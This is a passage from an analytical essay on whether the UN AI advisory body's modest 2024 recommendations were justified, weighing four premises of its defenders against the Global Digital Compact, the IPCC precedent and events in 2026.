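Speaking about trust at the event, Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, said the public had to feel that everyone developing, deploying and using AI "is held accountable". None of the seven recommendations would have made Google answerable to anyone new. A company could therefore support both accountability and the report without accepting any additional duty.

Staff from Microsoft and OpenAI also sat on the advisory body, but the report states that its wording does not imply endorsement by members' employers. OpenAI's leaders had asked for something stronger. In May 2023, five months before Guterres appointed the experts, they wrote publicly that superintelligence would probably need an international authority like the IAEA, with the power to inspect systems and test them against safety standards. Although that proposal concerned future systems and placed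 no burden on the company at the time, it makes it harder to argue that the whole industry would have opposed any discussion of an agency.

At the launch of the Global Dialogue in 2025, Microsoft and Meta spoke about infrastructure and the American AI Action Plan. Their remarks have no bearing on whether the UN should have asked for more. CSIS thought the dialogue also helped such companies promote their own "AI for Good" programmes.

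*Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading American AI laboratories stayed away from Geneva in July 2026, when the AI for Good summit and the first Global Dialogue took place side by side. Companies can easily support light institutions, but they can also easily ignore them, since executives have little reason to attend a forum that cannot decide anything affecting them.

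### Support from outside researchers

Independent researchers have mostly defended the bodies that governments later created, rather than the report. Morse and colleagues backed the scientific panel in 2025 and suggested how to organise it. In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), three legal scholars called the dialogue a potentially "connective space" where governments can compare the approaches of the G7, the OECD and others and make them compatible where appropriate.

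The British think tank Chatham House made a more limited case in *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). It thought a proposal from the Geneva meeting for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives without creating a global regulator, was worth pursuing. The dialogue could not bind the United States or China, but other countries could use it to agree on common ways of evaluating AI systems, so that a developer would not need a separate certificate for each market.

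The claim that the report was a sound minimum is easier to defend than Guterres's talk of an international architecture for AI, because it is less ambitious. It also means giving up on controlling the companies that build the most capable models, since most of those companies are American or Chinese.

### The four premises

Put together, the defenders' argument has four premises:

1. Global rules on AI are legitimate only if every country can take part in making them.
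2. In 2024 governments would have rejected anything stronger.
3. Modest bodies can gain powers later.
4. If the modest bodies fail, little is lost.

The argument does not need every premise to be completely true. But if the second is false, the report was weaker than it had to be, and if the third is false, a small start may not lead to anything larger.

### Does legitimacy need universal membership?

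Legitimacy here means that people and governments have good reason to accept an institution's decisions, even those they dislike. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke explains that many developing countries look to the UN for legitimacy because they have found it painful to correct rules that richer states wrote first, and they want to avoid repeating that with AI.

Oweke uses tax as an example of how leaving countries out at the start can bring a challenge later. The OECD led an agreement on how to tax multinational companies, but many developing countries thought it unfairly divided the right to tax, and they are now pursuing a UN convention on tax cooperation. Oweke once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, and so knows their reasoning well but is not a neutral observer.

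Attendance gives the premise some support. More than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states came to the first Global Dialogue, according to EJIL: Talk!, while fewer than 30 countries endorsed each declaration from the first two AI summits, at Bletchley and Seoul. The gap narrowed in 2026, when more than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

One objection is that institutions also gain legitimacy from results. The Financial Action Task Force, which the advisory body praised as a template, began with seven rich countries but gained influence far beyond them. The advisory body therefore cannot have thought every useful international body must start with universal membership.

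A more serious difficulty is that wide membership can leave little to agree on. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! compared governments' statements in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the statements of the Group of 77, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. Japan's omission means the split was not simply between rich democracies and everyone else. The scholars thought the dialogue could deliver commitments on only one recurring theme, access to AI technology.

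The first premise is therefore sound for rules that are meant to apply everywhere. It is less convincing for safety tests or scientific reports, which can be useful to countries that did not help produce them.

### Would governments have accepted more?

The Global Digital Compact is the best evidence on the second premise, because governments had heard the report's main proposals in briefings and adopted the Compact three days after the report came out. ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces the Compact's paragraphs on AI and on implementation. The commitment on data governance is in a separate part of the Compact.

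| Recommendation | What governments did in the Compact | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | **Kept**, with a requirement for geographic balance | 40 members; a preliminary report in July and a brief on AI agents in September; first full report due in 2027 |
| Policy dialogue | **Kept**, without promising two meetings a year | Meets once a year; first session in July 2026, second due in May 2027 |
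| Standards exchange | **Dropped**; they called on standards organisations to work together | Costa Rica has proposed shared terms and risk categories by 2027 |
| Capacity development network | **Changed** to partnerships and the use of existing UN mechanisms | Brazil backed a network of centres in June 2026 |
| Global fund | **Changed** to a request for voluntary financing options | A target, but no fund |
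| AI data framework | **Changed** to a working group on data governance under a UN commission | The group is due to report to the Assembly by its 2026–27 session |
| AI office | **Changed** to an office for all digital technology | In operation, with the panel and the dialogue among its work |

Governments kept the two proposals that produce reports and discussion, and later arranged for both to rely on volunteers and borrowed staff. They were also willing to have the office, which could take over the technology envoy's staff and budget. When a proposal needed a lot of new money, they asked for options.

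The standards bodies and a UN commission that dealt with data and development were already working in the areas covered by the report's proposals on standards and data. These organisations had their own members and procedures. Money does not explain what happened to the proposals, since a register of definitions is cheap. Governments seem to have accepted new UN functions when these cost little, bound nobody and took nothing away from an established organisation.

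Governments weakened even modest proposals, so they would probably have rejected an agency with inspectors, which supports the second premise. But the report was not itself a minimal consensus, since governments accepted less than it recommended, and the Compact comes closer to being one.

Later negotiations also support this defence. Diplomats began reading the first draft of the resolution on the panel and the dialogue on 1 April 2025 and were on their fifth reading by 12 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The Assembly did not adopt the text until late August, even though the text gave neither body power over anyone. CSIS called the result a "minimum common denominator". The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, noted that successive drafts of the Compact had also become vaguer as diplomats sought consensus.

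Critics can answer that negotiators usually weaken proposals, so experts who begin with what seems feasible will end up with less. On this view, the advisory body should have asked for an agency in order to get a stronger panel. The Compact does not show whether the critics are right, because the body did not recommend an agency and governments never had to respond to one. A bolder request might have left more room to bargain, or it might have led reluctant governments to reject the panel as a first step towards inspections.

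Another objection is that most UN members might have voted for a stronger body. Governments adopted the Compact by consensus, but the General Assembly can also act by majority, as it did when it appointed the panel in 2026 over American opposition. But a majority cannot give inspectors access to laboratories and data centres in the United States if the American government refuses. For an agency with inspectors, the consent of the United States and China matters more than the number of votes. China had said it would support an international AI agency, while the United States opposed even new panels and funds.

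Some stronger measures would not have needed American consent. Willing governments could have reviewed one another's AI rules, met twice a year, or paid for a study of how an agency might work. The report recommended two meetings a year, but governments agreed to only one. It did not formally recommend peer review or a study, so the Compact is not evidence that governments would have refused them. The second premise is well supported for inspection and enforcement, but much less so for preparatory work.

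Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, gave the defenders' view in July 2026 when asked how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI. "The UN is always the sum of 193 member states," she replied (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). This fairly describes what the UN can adopt, but it is a weaker excuse for the independent experts who wrote the report, because their task was to advise governments and they did not have to negotiate for them.

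### What the climate panel gained

Defenders think scientific agreement must come before stronger institutions. "The world cannot govern what it cannot understand," Guterres said when the AI panel released its preliminary report (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The advisory body's main model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), so it is a suitable test of the third premise.

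The UN's weather and environment bodies set up the IPCC in 1988. It published its first assessment in 1990, and that December the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate treaty. Governments adopted the treaty in 1992. It committed them to cooperate and report on their emissions, but set no binding limits. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for richer countries only and took effect in 2005. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target.

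The IPCC still assesses research, as it did in 1990, and never gained the power to limit emissions or inspect a power station. The obligations came from separate treaties, which governments had to negotiate and ratify. So the precedent contradicts the premise as worded, but supports a weaker version, that a modest scientific body helps governments agree to create stronger rules elsewhere.

If the AI panel could grow into a regulator, its supporters would only need to protect it and wait. If the climate pattern applies, someone also has to start treaty negotiations. The Assembly started climate negotiations within months of the first climate assessment, but the AI panel's first full report is not due until 2027.

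Governments approve the summary of a major IPCC report line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to disown. The AI panel's members write and approve their own text, so they can publish faster, but a government that dislikes the result can more easily say it never agreed to it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that such panels need both scientific independence and political support, and that they lose authority if they fail to balance the two.

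The comparison is weakest on timing. The IPCC was created four years before the first climate treaty and 17 years before any binding limits took effect. At the slower of the growth rates the AI panel reported, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every seven months, which would make it more than 100 times as long after four years. Nobody knows whether that pace will continue, but governments that follow the climate timetable could be negotiating over systems very different from those the panel first assessed.

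The UN has taken some small steps towards stronger functions. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* page lists an "AI Governance for Humanity Lab" as part of its AI work. According to Chatham House, the lab has proposed shared incident reporting and crisis protocols. The advisory body had left incident reporting to voluntary exchange and dropped its own plan for an emergency capacity, so the idea of stronger functions has returned within two years, though still only as a proposal.

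Guterres went further at the opening of the first dialogue in July 2026, where he called for far-reaching worldwide controls on AI, as Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reported. His speech fits the defenders' claim that the 2024 plan was only a beginning, but he cannot create such controls himself.

The next formal opportunity is a high-level review of the Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then ask the dialogue to produce a negotiated agreement or begin work on a treaty. They could also close the panel and the dialogue if they judge them ineffective.

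### What failure would cost

The fourth premise is true of money, since the panel and the dialogue are cheap. The more important risk is that a weak body could take the place of a stronger one. After a serious incident, a government that does not want binding rules could say that the matter is already under discussion in the UN dialogue. Preparing for the dialogue's two-day meetings could also take up the time of officials and experts who might otherwise have worked on a treaty.

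This could happen only if governments were likely to create something stronger without the UN bodies, and the fate of the seven recommendations suggests they were not. The UN bodies also have not stopped governments from acting elsewhere. On 16 July 2026, ten days after the first dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in China. In early September, ministers from the G20 group of large economies, including China, agreed a statement on emerging technologies that covered innovation policy and training for workers. *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, presents the two events as rival Chinese and American offers to poorer countries.

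Another risk is that countries will put their effort into groups led by China or the United States if the dialogue produces nothing useful. Oweke expects failure at the UN to lead to more incompatible national rules, with the most influential states spreading their own. Countries with the least influence in other forums would lose the most.

This makes it hard to hold both the first premise and the fourth. If the UN is the only forum where every country can take part in making rules on AI, then discrediting it would do serious harm. Anyone who says that failure there would do little harm must therefore accept that the forum is less important than its defenders say.

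A weak body can also do harm through what it publishes, even if its reports bind no one. Salvaggio warned that governments will use the scientific panel's assessment as a reference, and may copy its vague account of who is responsible for AI's harms into their own policies. If the panel improved its wording, the same influence would help.

The panel and the dialogue are more likely to be neglected than suddenly closed. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and Chatham House pointed out that his successor could give the dialogue less attention but cannot abolish it alone, because the General Assembly created it. A neglected dialogue would be worse than a closed one in one respect, since governments could still cite it as a reason not to build anything else. The review of the Compact could reduce that risk if governments decided beforehand what both bodies must achieve to continue.
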